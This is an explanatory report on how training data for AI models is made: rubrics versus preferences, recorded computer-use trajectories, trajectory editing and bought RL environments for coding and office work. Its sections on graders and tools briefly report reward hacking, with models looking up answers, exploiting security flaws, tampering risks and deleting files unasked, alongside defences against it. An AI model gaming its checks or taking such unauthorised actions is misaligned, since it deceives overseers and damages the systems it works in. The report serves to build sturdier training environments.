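Preferences did better than rubric scores in both litigation and transactional work, and at every level of experience, though the advantage was smallest among the most senior lawyers. All eight AI graders the researchers tried also did better when comparing documents than when scoring them with a rubric.

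The rubrics did poorly partly because they gave documents of different quality the same points on about three-quarters of the criterion-level comparisons. The instructions called for documents that differed in qualities such as depth of analysis and willingness to take a position, which a checklist of required content may not measure.

The other explanation is length. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so a lawyer who always preferred the longer document would have chosen the better one almost every time. The researchers rewrote the weaker documents to make them longer than the better ones, then had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons. The share who preferred the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

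If length helps the longer document equally in both versions, it accounts for half of that 26.6-point drop, or 13.3 points. That is about 66% of the original preference, which was 20.3 points above chance. With lengths balanced, lawyers would have chosen the better document about 57% of the time. This is only slightly above the 54.2% for rubrics, although the two figures come from different sets of judgments and the researchers didn't adjust the rubric scores for length. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, because a longer legal analysis often covers more.

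Yang and colleagues did not train any models. Their results support asking lawyers for preferences when the aim is to rank documents quickly. A developer choosing a reward for RL also has to consider that rubrics can be reused on new answers, while preferences become outdated.

### Can a model write the rubric?

A developer could avoid most of the expense by having a model write the criteria. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RubricBench* on 1,147 pairs of answers. They chose many misleading pairs, for example ones where the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. AI judges had to pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote from the prompt, or with one experts wrote from the same prompt.

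Across seven judges, accuracy was about 26 percentage points higher with human-written rubrics than with the judges' own. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, went from 58.0% to 85.3%. Machine-written rubrics performed worst on safety. In one setup, the same model picked the better answer in 25.3% of safety cases with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones.

For example, one user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing rate. The machine-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards an answer that assumed a rate of 3% and penalises the one that asked.

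Writing more criteria didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it sampled, but two human-written criteria raised it to 75.4%. Across five methods of writing rubrics automatically, more than half of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Newer systems also tend to write long rubrics. *Rubricon* (2026) produced an average of 41.9 criteria per task on *ProfBench* (2025), a set of chemistry, physics, consulting and finance tasks, compared with 30.5 written by professionals.

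Three months after RubricBench, *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) nearly closed the gap between human rubrics and the judge's own. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B as judge, its method reached 82.8% on the same pairs, compared with 83.1% using human rubrics and 59.0% using rubrics the judge wrote itself. The method learned its criteria from people's choices, without anyone writing them.

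The method starts with about 36,600 comparisons from HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's dataset of human preferences. A model looks at each pair and proposes criteria that the preferred answer meets better than the other. This produces a bank of about 1,000 criteria, such as whether an answer gives exactly the number of items requested. For a new prompt, a small program selects six, and the judge compares the two answers on each. The overall result is:

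margin = Σ (relevance × importance × difference)

The difference is positive if the first answer does better on that criterion and negative if the second does. Relevance depends on the prompt, while importance is the same for every prompt. The method learns both from the human comparisons. It then finds pairs it gets wrong or only narrowly right, has a model write more answers that are plausible but slightly worse, and adds criteria that distinguish between the answers. Counting the selected criteria equally, instead of using the learned weights, cut accuracy to 64.3%.

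The result doesn't extend far beyond RubricBench. On three general tests of judging, the method averaged 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for the same judge with no rubric. It helped considerably with precise instructions but made the judge worse on safety, where accuracy fell from 91.4% to 82.8% on one test and from 83.3% to 72.4% on another. RubricBench may have favoured the method, because some of its pairs come from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping examples from their training data, but the remaining examples would still share the style of the questions and the annotators' tastes. They didn't test the criteria as a reward for RL.

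Even on RubricBench, the learned and human criteria often gave correct judgments on different pairs. For example, when a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, the learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions, while the human rubric required the revised text.

The studies look less contradictory when we compare what each model was given. The first two rows below show HealthBench scores after training, and the last two show how often a judge picked the better answer.

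| Study | What the machine had besides the prompt | Machine-written criteria | Human-written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Nothing | 32.0% | 34.8% |
| Gunjal and colleagues | A reference answer | 35.9% | 34.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | Nothing | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | A bank learned from human preferences | 82.8% | 83.1% |

In these studies, models wrote worse criteria than people when they had only the prompt, but about equally good ones when they could draw on some other expression of human judgment. Experts are therefore needed more to show what a good answer is than to write out the criteria. Safety is still an exception, at least for Sun and colleagues' method.

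### What the annotation tool has to do

The simplest part of the tool is an editor in which an expert writes one criterion per line, gives it points, and marks whether it describes something to include or to avoid. Most of the other features check whether another person or a machine will interpret the criterion as the expert meant it.

At Surge, rubric writers first read several model answers and restate in their own words what the user wants. Mehta and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based on a literal reading of the request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary. The RubricBench annotators, by contrast, saw no answers before writing, so that they couldn't tailor the rubric to a particular one. That is sensible for a test, but for training, a writer who has seen the model's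 usual mistakes can write criteria that catch them.

Next, the author runs a trial by grading a reference answer by hand and checking that the AI grader reaches the same verdict. The author then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the grader's does too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader objected to "his heart". The author fixed the criterion by defining alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds. Testing the bookkeeper's vague taxi criterion on an answer that blames the card statement would expose the problem in the same way.

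The tool should also show how several models score on the whole rubric, so that authors can avoid tasks that every answer passes or every answer fails. Surge's authors test frontier models while writing tasks and use the results to adjust the difficulty.

Overlapping criteria distort the score by counting the same thing twice. If the bookkeeper already had a criterion about the hotel bill and added another, "explains the extra $180," an answer would earn double points for one discovery. Software can flag criteria with similar wording, and Sun and colleagues' method does this to remove near-duplicates from its bank. But these two criteria share few words, so a person would probably have to notice the overlap. Criteria can also be split too far. Mehta and colleagues advise testing the smallest meaningful unit, because very small criteria can give partial credit to an answer that is confidently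 wrong.

A second expert then reviews the rubric. At Surge, a senior reviewer settles any disagreement. For RubricBench, two annotators wrote separate rubrics for each prompt, and a senior reviewer merged them, keeping only the criteria that both supported and removing vague or unnecessary ones. This roughly doubles the writing cost, but it catches personal preferences that trial grading would miss, because an AI grader can apply an eccentric criterion without difficulty.

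Judges can make grading errors even with a good rubric. Zhang and colleagues found that judges using human-written rubrics sometimes noticed that an answer failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway because it explained things better. They suggest marking which criteria are essential and giving explicit weights, so that good presentation can't make up for a failed requirement.

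## Recorded computer work: AgentNet and the editing of agent trajectories

A rubric for scoring a corrected spreadsheet is of little use if the model can't find the right cell and save the change. To teach models to operate software, developers returned to demonstrations, which rankings had partly displaced in 2023. This time they wanted trajectories that pair each screen a person saw with the person's next action.

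AgentNet, a public dataset from the University of Hong Kong, the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and others, is the best-documented case. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the dataset was made and used to train models. It contains 22,625 tasks, about 12,000 on Windows and 5,000 each on macOS and Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The tasks cover more than 140 applications and 190 websites and take an average of 18.6 steps.

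Most of the 634 annotators were students, employees of annotation companies or crowd workers. They chose their own tasks from a list of about 200 applications and websites, because not everyone knew the professional tools. The researchers asked for more than 15 steps per task and rejected tasks with fewer than five. In an automated analysis, only 12.9% of the tasks involved professional knowledge, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may not have known the most efficient way to do a task. AgentNet therefore mostly shows how ordinary users work rather than how experts do.

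Annotation took six months and cost about $20,000, or less than a dollar per task. At the reported speed of ten tasks an hour, that is roughly $9 an hour.

### From a recording to training steps

The recorder runs in the background on the annotator's own computer. It saves a video of the screen, every mouse and keyboard signal, and the accessibility tree, which is a structured list of the buttons, text and other elements on the screen. Before submitting a task, annotators can replay it with a short clip and a description for each action.

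Recording on personal computers creates a privacy problem. Annotators sign a consent form, and nothing leaves their computer until they review the recording and upload it themselves. A member of the research team then checks it, and GPT-4o rates how sensitive it is. The model sometimes wrongly flags recordings, such as when a password field on the screen is empty. The researchers reject any task that contains private information. They also accept that the dataset leaves out people who declined to take part once they understood the risks.

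A typical recording contains thousands of small events, far too many to train on, so software merges them into a few meaningful actions. If the bookkeeper from the expense example corrects the taxi fare, hundreds of mouse positions and several key presses become three steps: click on the cell, type "46", press Enter.

Each action also needs a screenshot from just before it happened. The software goes back to before the mouse began to move and takes the last frame that looks different. It doesn't use the last frame before the click because the cursor is already on the right cell by then, which would reveal where to click.

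### Adding the reasoning afterwards

The recordings show what people did but not why. Wang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to add the reasoning, at about 60 cents per task. The model compared the screenshots before and after each action and flagged wrong or redundant steps. Training skipped those steps, but the reasoning for later ones could include the mistake and how to recover from it, so annotators didn't have to work without errors. In separate roles, the model wrote the reasoning for each correct step, given the goal, the history and the person's action, and rewrote vague task descriptions.

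*UI-TARS* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, warns that reasoning written for an action that is already known may only justify the action instead of reflecting how someone would have chosen it. To avoid this, ByteDance had an early version of its agent propose reasoning and an action several times without seeing the person's action, and kept the reasoning that led to the same action.

For a later model, ByteDance had annotators say what they were thinking while they worked, much as Molmo's annotators had talked about images. According to *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), a pilot study that added reasoning to finished recordings had failed because it was nearly impossible to reconstruct the annotators' thoughts. ByteDance recruited experts to demonstrate complex tasks and novices to work out unfamiliar ones, since a novice's trial and error shows how to proceed without knowing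 the software.

### What training on AgentNet achieved

The main test was OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on real desktop systems, with a program that checks the final state of the computer. A model trained on about 27,000 trajectories without the added reasoning succeeded on 4.4% of the tasks. With the full method and a similar number of trajectories, the success rate was 18.5%, but the full method also changed other things, such as how many earlier screenshots the model saw. In a narrower test, replacing short reasoning with longer reasoning that discusses errors raised the score from 11.5% to 15.3%.

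Larger models did much better. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test, OpenCUA-32B scored 34.8%, compared with 3.9% for the model it started from. OpenCUA-72B scored 45.0%, the best result for an open model at the time and slightly above Claude 4 Sonnet. But its training data also included 8,000 trajectories that OpenAI's o3 had helped to produce, so its score can't be attributed to people's recordings alone. Both models also trained on general text and on data for locating buttons and other screen elements.

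These scores are now far behind the best. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026. People scored 72.36% on the original OSWorld, according to the benchmark tracker Steel.dev.

### Repairing an agent's attempt

Once an agent can do part of a task, a person can correct its attempt instead of recording the whole task from the start. Suppose the bookkeeper asks an agent to fix the expense claims. The agent opens both files, compares them and correctly deletes the duplicate hotel bill. It then changes the taxi fare on the card statement from $46 to $64 and reports that both totals are now $6,288.

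The bookkeeper reads the steps up to the first mistake, the edit to the card statement. The agent chose the right tool but gave it the wrong file, cell and value. The bookkeeper corrects the call and saves both versions, which gives the developer two kinds of training data.

| | Imitation example | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The request and all steps before the error | The same |
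| Correct action | `set_cell("claims", "D31", 46)` | The same |
| Rejected action | None | `set_cell("statement", "D23", 64)` |

The developer can use the first for SFT and the second for direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The correction also affects everything after it. The final report should now give a total of $6,270, and any later screenshots or tool results from the original attempt are out of date. Someone has to rerun the attempt from the corrected step or fix the rest of the record by hand. Otherwise the model would learn from a correct action followed by the wrong result.

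ByteDance avoided this problem by having people intervene while the agent was working. At each decision, the latest version of UI-TARS-2 proposed actions with its reasoning. The annotator accepted one or substituted a better one, and the computer carried it out. The resulting trajectories contain the situations the current model gets into, including its mistakes. Recordings of people alone may never include a recovery from an error that no person would make. As with rankings, ByteDance kept updating the model so that annotators dealt with its current weaknesses.

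### Trajectory editors

Labelbox added trajectory editing to its multimodal chat editor in March 2025. The editor lists an agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer step by step, with an edit button for each (Labelbox, 2025). Annotators can also rate the whole attempt or label a single step, for example as a planning error or a wrong tool call. In the company's demonstration, someone reformatted ten of an agent's reports as tables, and software used the edited versions to improve the agent's prompt without training the model.

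Four months later, Labelbox's *Teaching agents to use tools with human supervision* (2025) announced that a model could now call live external tools from inside the editor. If the model calls the wrong tool, the annotator can choose a different one and change the inputs.

The open-source tool Potato can be used to turn edited agent trajectories into training data. It can import logs from more than a dozen agent systems and display reasoning, actions and results in different colours, with screenshots where the log has them. Potato's *Trajectory Correction → SFT/DPO Training Data* describes an editor that shows each original step beside an editable copy. Insertions appear in green and deletions in red, and a project can require a reason for every change.

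When the annotator has finished, Potato exports the request with the corrected trajectory for SFT, and the request with both trajectories for DPO. SFT makes every step of the corrected trajectory more likely, including those the agent already got right. DPO depends only on the difference between the two trajectories, so the steps before the first edit, which are the same in both, cancel out.

Potato leaves unedited attempts out of both files on the grounds that training on an unchanged trajectory adds nothing. This is true of preference pairs, which need two versions, but doubtful for SFT, because an attempt that a person has checked and found correct is a good example to imitate. Meta had fine-tuned Llama 2 in a similar way, on the model's own best answers.

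### Why one good trajectory can be enough

One person interviewed for Barber and Denain's January 2026 article had noticed growth in SFT for tool use. This growth makes sense when a model rarely succeeds. Suppose it succeeds at a task 1% of the time and RL compares 16 attempts, as DeepSeek-R1's training did. There is about an 85% chance (0.99^16) that all 16 fail, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. With SFT, the model can learn straight away from each action in a single correct trajectory.

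But the trajectory doesn't have to come from a person. If another model can already do the task, its successful attempts will also serve.

### Fara-7B and machine-made trajectories

Microsoft tested this with Fara-7B, a small model that operates a web browser. It trained the model on 145,000 trajectories, all produced by other models (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, *Fara-7B*, 2025). One model generated tasks for real websites. Two agents worked together on each task, one planning and checking progress while the other used the browser. Other models judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

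Most attempts failed. In the initial set-up, only 3% of flight-booking attempts passed, compared with 43% for tasks invented while exploring one large collection of websites. Easier tasks therefore dominate the data, and more than half of the training trajectories came from that one collection, averaging about five actions each. The agents also stopped before any step that needed the user's permission, such as paying, so Fara-7B had no examples of what to do next.

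AgentNet cost about $32,000 in total, including the added reasoning, or about $1.40 per task, although the figure may not cover the researchers' own time. Microsoft reports a similar cost, about $1 per verified trajectory, for machine-generated data, so its claim that human data is prohibitively expensive is hard to accept as a general rule. For short tasks by non-experts, machines' bigger advantage is that a developer can run thousands of them at once.

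In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Microsoft's newer models on tasks carried out by GPT-5.4. They kept a trajectory only if it was correct and efficient, and if GPT-5.4 had asked the user's permission where necessary. On Online-Mind2Web, a test with 300 tasks on popular websites, the 9-billion-parameter version succeeded 63.4% of the time, compared with 34.1% for Fara-7B. The data doesn't explain the whole gain, because the 9-billion-parameter version also started from a newer model than Fara-7B did. The 27-billion-parameter version reached 72.3%. GPT-5.4 itself reached 83.4%, which the researchers treat as an approximate upper limit for a model trained to imitate it.

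Microsoft recorded people using six kinds of site, including email and calendars, and a coding agent used the recordings to build working copies as practice sites. People then reviewed each copy, usually three to five times. The recordings showed what the practice sites should do and no longer served as examples to imitate.

### Comparing human and machine trajectories

Fara-7B's results don't show whether machine-generated trajectories are better than AgentNet's, because Fara-7B worked in a browser and OpenCUA's models worked on a desktop. Two later studies compare human and machine-generated trajectories more directly.

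Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, further trained the same 7-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS separately on AgentNet and on 93,000 machine-made trajectories. Its OSWorld score fell from 26.3% to between 8% and 10% with AgentNet but rose to 45.0% with the machine data. However, the comparison favored the machine data, which was a much larger dataset and was used for about 4,800 training steps, compared with 750 for AgentNet. After roughly 700 steps, the model trained on machine data had reached only 27.3%, which cuts the gap from 35 percentage points to about 17. Some of the machine tasks also began from OSWorld's own example desktops, while AgentNet's makers had deliberately avoided overlap with OSWorld's tasks.

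*OpenCUA* had reported large gains from AgentNet, so the dataset can be useful. *OpenCUA* started from models with little ability to use a computer and mixed the recordings with other data. Jung and colleagues started from a model that ByteDance had already trained to use computers.

Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI ran a fairer test in *MolmoWeb*. They gave crowd workers and an AI agent the same instructions, collected 2,700 trajectories from each, and trained the same model on each set.

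| Test | Human trajectories | Machine trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| DeepShop | 19.8% | 24.4% |
| WebVoyager | 35.4% | 53.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 9.0% | 16.8% |

Gupta and colleagues suggest that people explored more and took detours, especially on unfamiliar websites. The AI agent also read a text version of each page that labelled every element, which probably helped it act more directly. In a larger experiment, adding 28,000 human trajectories to 106,000 machine-generated ones raised the WebVoyager score by 0.7 points and lowered the Online-Mind2Web score by 0.6.

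The human and AI trajectories in this test still differed in how their reasoning was produced. The AI agent produced its reasoning as it worked, whereas a model added reasoning to the human trajectories afterwards, the approach that had failed in ByteDance's pilot. Some of the AI agent's advantage may therefore come from better reasoning rather than better actions.

A fair comparison of human and agent trajectories would use the same tasks, starting files, base model and budget. It would apply one standard for accepting trajectories and have both people and agents explain their actions as they worked. The training method should also match, as should the permitted actions and step limit in the final test. A shared platform such as *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which runs SFT, RL and 12 existing tests through the same set-up, would help with this.

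The choice of tasks matters most, because keeping only the tasks that the agent completed excludes the cases where a developer would most need a person. Neither study used specialists working in their own field, so neither tested expert demonstrations.

Training data for specialist software may not have to come from people, though. *OS-Wizard* (2026) reports training a 27-billion-parameter model on 10,919 machine-collected trajectories. The model's success rate on a test of scientific applications rose from 5.9% to 64.1%, above the 59.8% reported for people.

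Some developers still pay for recordings of less common work. *UI-Mate* (2026) explains that automatic collection favours tasks that agents can already do and software that is easy to set up. Its makers therefore add human recordings of real workflows, repairing damaged screenshots where possible instead of discarding the recording. A model adds the reasoning without changing the recorded actions.

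These recordings may be most useful for longer tasks, which cost far more to record. The 108 workflows in *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, 2026) take people a median of about 1.6 hours, whereas AgentNet's annotators recorded ten tasks an hour. At the $75 to $150 an hour that Surge's hiring subsidiary advertises for specialists, recording a workflow of that median length would cost $120 to $240 before any checking.

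## Coding tasks and simulated workplaces sold to AI labs

A recording of someone working shows a model one way to do a job. To learn the job by reinforcement learning (RL), the model needs an environment to practise in. Developers buy or build two main kinds of environment, one for coding and one for office work, which depend on paid experts to very different degrees.

### A coding task made from an old bug fix

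Suppose an open-source expense program warns users about duplicate claims but misses a duplicate if one entry ends with an extra space. A user reports the bug. A developer fixes it and adds a test, a short program that enters the same hotel bill twice, once with the extra space, and checks that the warning appears. Programmers call the user's report an issue and the developer's changes a pull request. The project's public repository keeps every earlier version of the code.

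These records contain nearly everything a training task needs. A task builder can restore the code from before the fix, give the model the user's report as its instruction, and use the developer's test to grade the result.

In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated this process at the company Nebius. They began with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories written mainly in Python. They kept a pull request only if the project had accepted it and it resolved a single issue, changed no more than 15 files, and included both a fix and tests. About 153,400 remained.

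The next step was to get the old code running, and most projects need particular versions of other software. For earlier datasets, people had worked these out by hand. Here a language model read each project's installation guide and similar files, wrote as many as three sets of installation instructions, and revised them when something went wrong. It got at least one task working in only 31% of the repositories.

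Finally, software ran the developer's tests before and after applying the fix. A task was kept only if at least one test failed before the fix, all the failing tests passed after it, and the fix broke no test that had previously passed. This left 21,336 tasks, or 14% of the candidates and less than 5% of the original pull requests.

A task can meet all these conditions and still be unfair. If the developer's test expects the warning to read "Possible duplicate" and the user's report doesn't include that wording, a model could fix the bug and fail the test. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to spot such problems, using about 3,800 examples labeled by human reviewers. The model was correct 67% of the time about whether the tests were fair. It was correct 79% of the time about whether the issue was clear, which is no better than always giving the more common label. The model's labels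 can help a buyer filter tasks, but they are a poor substitute for a programmer's judgment.

### A task in a simulated office

Companies don't publish their emails, spreadsheets and client reports with tests attached, so someone has to create the materials and the tests. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann et al., 2026) describes how Mercor built 33 simulated projects in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Mercor published them as a test for models, but a training task has the same parts.

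Mercor surveyed 227 professionals about how they spend their working hours. Teams of experts then carried out fictional projects, taking roles such as partner and analyst, with one person playing the customer. Over 5 to 10 days they emailed each other, did research, and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides. The resulting files, an average of 166 per project, became the simulated office. A model works with these files through nine applications, including mail, chat, a calendar and a spreadsheet program.

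Experts then wrote 480 tasks based on these files. One of the shortest is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the share price implied by a valuation model and the diluted earnings per share in a particular set of accounts. If the share price were $24.00 and diluted earnings per share were $0.96, the answer would be 25.00. An AI model that used basic earnings per share of $1.00 instead would answer 24.00 and fail.

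Each task has a rubric with an average of four criteria, and a model passes only if it meets all of them. To check the rubric, the task writers wrote a correct answer and graded it by hand. They also ran leading models on the tasks while writing them, and used the results to make the tasks harder.

Mercor then arranged blind solves of 96 of the tasks, each done from scratch by an expert who had neither written nor reviewed it. The experts took an average of 1.37 hours, compared with the estimate of 1.70. They also exposed minor problems in 10% of the tasks, even though every task had already been reviewed several times. Mercor corrected similar problems in the rest of the set.

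An AI grader agreed with experts on 98.5% of 747 verdicts, far more often than GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on HealthBench. The criteria here probably leave less room for interpretation, since many concern a specific figure or fact. In January 2026, the best model passed 24.0% of the tasks but met 39.5% of the criteria on average. Vidgen and colleagues note that the share of criteria met can be more useful for training than the pass rate because it rewards partial progress.

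Mercor's teams built each office before anyone wrote tasks for it. According to *WorkWorlds* (2026), some other simulated companies contain only the systems and data their tasks need, without the history a real company accumulates. Surge AI starts from the tasks because it considers a large world worthless if it supports only trivial tasks. Neither vendor has shown which approach trains better models.

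### What programmers and domain experts contribute

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a fairly clear division of labour. Software engineers build the environment, while finance professionals, doctors or lawyers describe the work, design the tasks, write expected solutions and decide what the grader should reward.

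The engineers often copy existing software. Some companies hire overseas developers to reproduce the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. An AI lab pays for a copy once and can reuse it to train later models.

For the expense task, a programmer would copy the expense system, add a way to restore the original records after each attempt, and write the code that checks the result. The bookkeeper would decide which errors to plant and which corrections to accept. Many companies mark a duplicate claim as void instead of deleting it, so auditors can see what happened. A programmer who didn't know this might write a grader that requires exactly one hotel row and therefore rejects the more professional answer.

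Large environments also need people to fill them with believable records. Surge's CoreCraft, a fictional online shop for computer parts, has more than 2,500 records of such things as customers, orders and warranties, along with 23 tools for searching and changing them. Surge credits domain experts with designing the tasks, annotators with creating the records, and expert evaluators with studying how models fail at the tasks.

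Coding needs fewer paid specialists because the original developers have already written a fix and a test. But one researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, though some make better engineering trade-offs than others. Judging those trade-offs still takes an experienced programmer.

### Why the pass rate matters

RL on these tasks usually relies on the formula from DeepSeek-R1's training, which compares each attempt's reward with those of its group. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433:

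advantage of a pass = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

advantage of a failure = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the computing spent on them is wasted.

A task is therefore useful only if a group is likely to contain both passes and failures. If attempts are independent, the chances are as follows.

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed result in 8 attempts | Chance of a mixed result in 64 attempts |
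|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to pass a task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, the chance of at least one success is about 73% in 64 attempts and about 92% in 128.

At the other end, developers might retire a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%. The table shows that a model can still learn from such a task, so developers presumably drop it because the same computing would achieve more on a harder one. They may also keep some tasks with a pass rate of zero in reserve, because a model may start to solve them after improving on easier ones.

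*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation. In the example above, this would give advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. The choice matters most for rare successes. A single pass in 64 attempts has an advantage of +7.94 with the division and +0.98 without it. The larger advantage reinforces that attempt more strongly, which is useful if the model found a genuine solution but harmful if it found a loophole.

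Small changes in a task's wording can make it much harder. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) cites tests by the vendor Turing in which agents scheduled meetings. The agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instructions gave each calendar's exact identifier, but only about 40% of the time when the instructions described the calendars in ordinary language. The ordinary-language version is closer to what a colleague would ask for and more useful for training.

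A low pass rate may also mean that a task is broken. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection AI, lists tasks that seemed difficult only because a website was inaccessible or the memory limit was too strict. When no model succeeds, having a person solve the task without seeing the solution is one of the few ways to show that it is possible.

### What practitioners told Epoch AI

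Little of this trade is public, so Barber and Denain's interviews for Epoch AI are among the best evidence of how it works. They spoke to nine of the 18 participants and received written answers from the other nine.

RL was the main use of what they bought and sold. An employee of one start-up estimated that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for tests by 10 or 20 to one. The interviews and Kourabi and Patel's analysis give these prices:

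| Item | Reported price | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | $200 to $2,000 each | Several interviewees |
| An unusually complex coding task | $20,000, but rarely | Interviewees, including a founder |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| A good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| A contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter | Interviewees, including a founder and a researcher |
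| Exclusive use | Four to five times the ordinary price | Two founders |

The premium for exclusive use is plausible because a vendor that promises a task to only one of the few bulk buyers gives up most of the market.

Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during RL, so a $200 task with a faulty grader could waste 12 times its price in computing. Mechanize has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the computing expense does explain why buyers care so much about quality.

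Reward hacking remained their main worry, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. In the expense program, for example, the repository's later history contains the developer's fix. If the task builder forgets to remove it, the model can look up the answer. Models have also searched the web for solutions. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust.

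Quality control also limited growth. A researcher at an AI developer complained that many vendors use AI to write copies of websites, and that these copies are buggy and useless for training.

Coding tasks were becoming more like a programmer's actual job, with a project tracker and an editor as well as the code. One interviewee thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and a founder said that these tasks were easy to make but improved other abilities less. Another expected office work to "explode" in 2026, and investors seem to agree. In October 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that backers including Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, had put $16 million into a start-up that builds simulated workplaces.

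The people interviewed are anonymous, so readers can't check their figures or tell how many were buyers and sellers. Founders benefit if customers believe that good tasks are scarce and expensive. Some of the most specific claims, including the premium for exclusivity and the 70% retirement rule, come from only one or two people. The price range for ordinary tasks is more reliable, because a researcher at a developer confirmed what a founder had said. The interviews describe the market at the start of 2026.

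### The tools around a task

Every attempt at a task has to start from the same state, so builders put the software and files in a container, a package that a computer can copy, run and delete. When Surge trained a model on CoreCraft, each attempt had its own container, so a refund issued in one attempt didn't appear in another. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training that needed millions of such isolated workspaces at once.

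Another layer connects the model to the software. It carries out the model's actions, such as clicking at a certain position or searching for an order, and returns the results. It also logs every action and observation. Engineers use the logs to find faults, and Kourabi and Patel report that developers also use them in later stages of training.

The grader needs testing as well. *UI-Mate* requires it to return 0 for the starting state and 1 for a correctly completed task. In the expense task, the untouched files must fail and the bookkeeper's corrected files must pass. For its command-line tasks, Reflection runs both checks five times, which also catches graders that give inconsistent results.

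These checks will not catch a grader that is too lenient, such as one that compares only the totals. Reflection therefore has an AI agent try to pass each command-line task without doing the work, and discards every task the agent passes this way.

Comparing the whole environment before and after an attempt helps catch unwanted changes. Mercor's software saves a snapshot at both points and gives the grader a log of what changed. In 36 of 30,720 attempts, models deleted files without being asked to.

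For coding tasks, Reflection moves the model's finished code to a separate container before testing it, so the model can't tamper with the tests. A second model then checks passing solutions for signs of cheating, and any solution it flags gets no credit for correctness. Reflection had to keep updating the second model's instructions during training as new tricks appeared. DeepSeek's agents went further, exploiting recently disclosed security flaws, taking answers from servers that supply software packages, and sometimes deleting files their own system needed.

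Buyers also need environments from different vendors to work with their training software. OpenEnv, an open-source project, offers a common way to package environments. Kourabi and Patel say Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies, and they believe it requires vendors to follow particular technical standards in most fields.

### Does training in one workplace help in others?

In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) at Surge tested whether skills a model learns in CoreCraft, a fictional computer shop, transfer to other work. A developer would gain little from a model that could work only in that shop. The researchers trained GLM 4.6, an open model, on 1,000 expert-written CoreCraft tasks, going through the set once with 16 attempts at each task. The model's reward was the share of rubric criteria it met. They then tested it on 150 other CoreCraft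 tasks and on tests from other organisations.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New CoreCraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL, making several tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail, customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The Toolathlon result is the most impressive, because its tasks include marking students' assignments and managing servers. The model also became more consistent, solving 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10 before training. It used 33 turns per task instead of 28, so part of the gain may come from checking its work more carefully.

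The same model took each test before and after training, so the results are good evidence that the training helped. They don't show that experts had to write the tasks, because Mehta and colleagues did not also train the model on machine-written tasks, a comparison they list as future work. Surge also sells environments of this kind. At the prices Barber and Denain report, 1,000 tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million, so a buyer has good reason to want a comparison with machine-written tasks.

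*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that RL in one environment greatly improves performance there but often makes a model worse in others. Its training environments included Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. CoreCraft's tasks have more in common with the outside tests, since both involve finding records, applying rules and using tools in the right order. Mehta and colleagues found the broadest gains on Toolathlon tasks with a similar structure.

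Training in machine-generated environments can also improve a model's performance on tasks outside them. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a model trained entirely in such environments. In an outside test where models run an online business for a simulated year, its average result was 3.4 times that of the model without this training, though each had only five runs. Its travel-planning score rose from 0.700 to 0.794.

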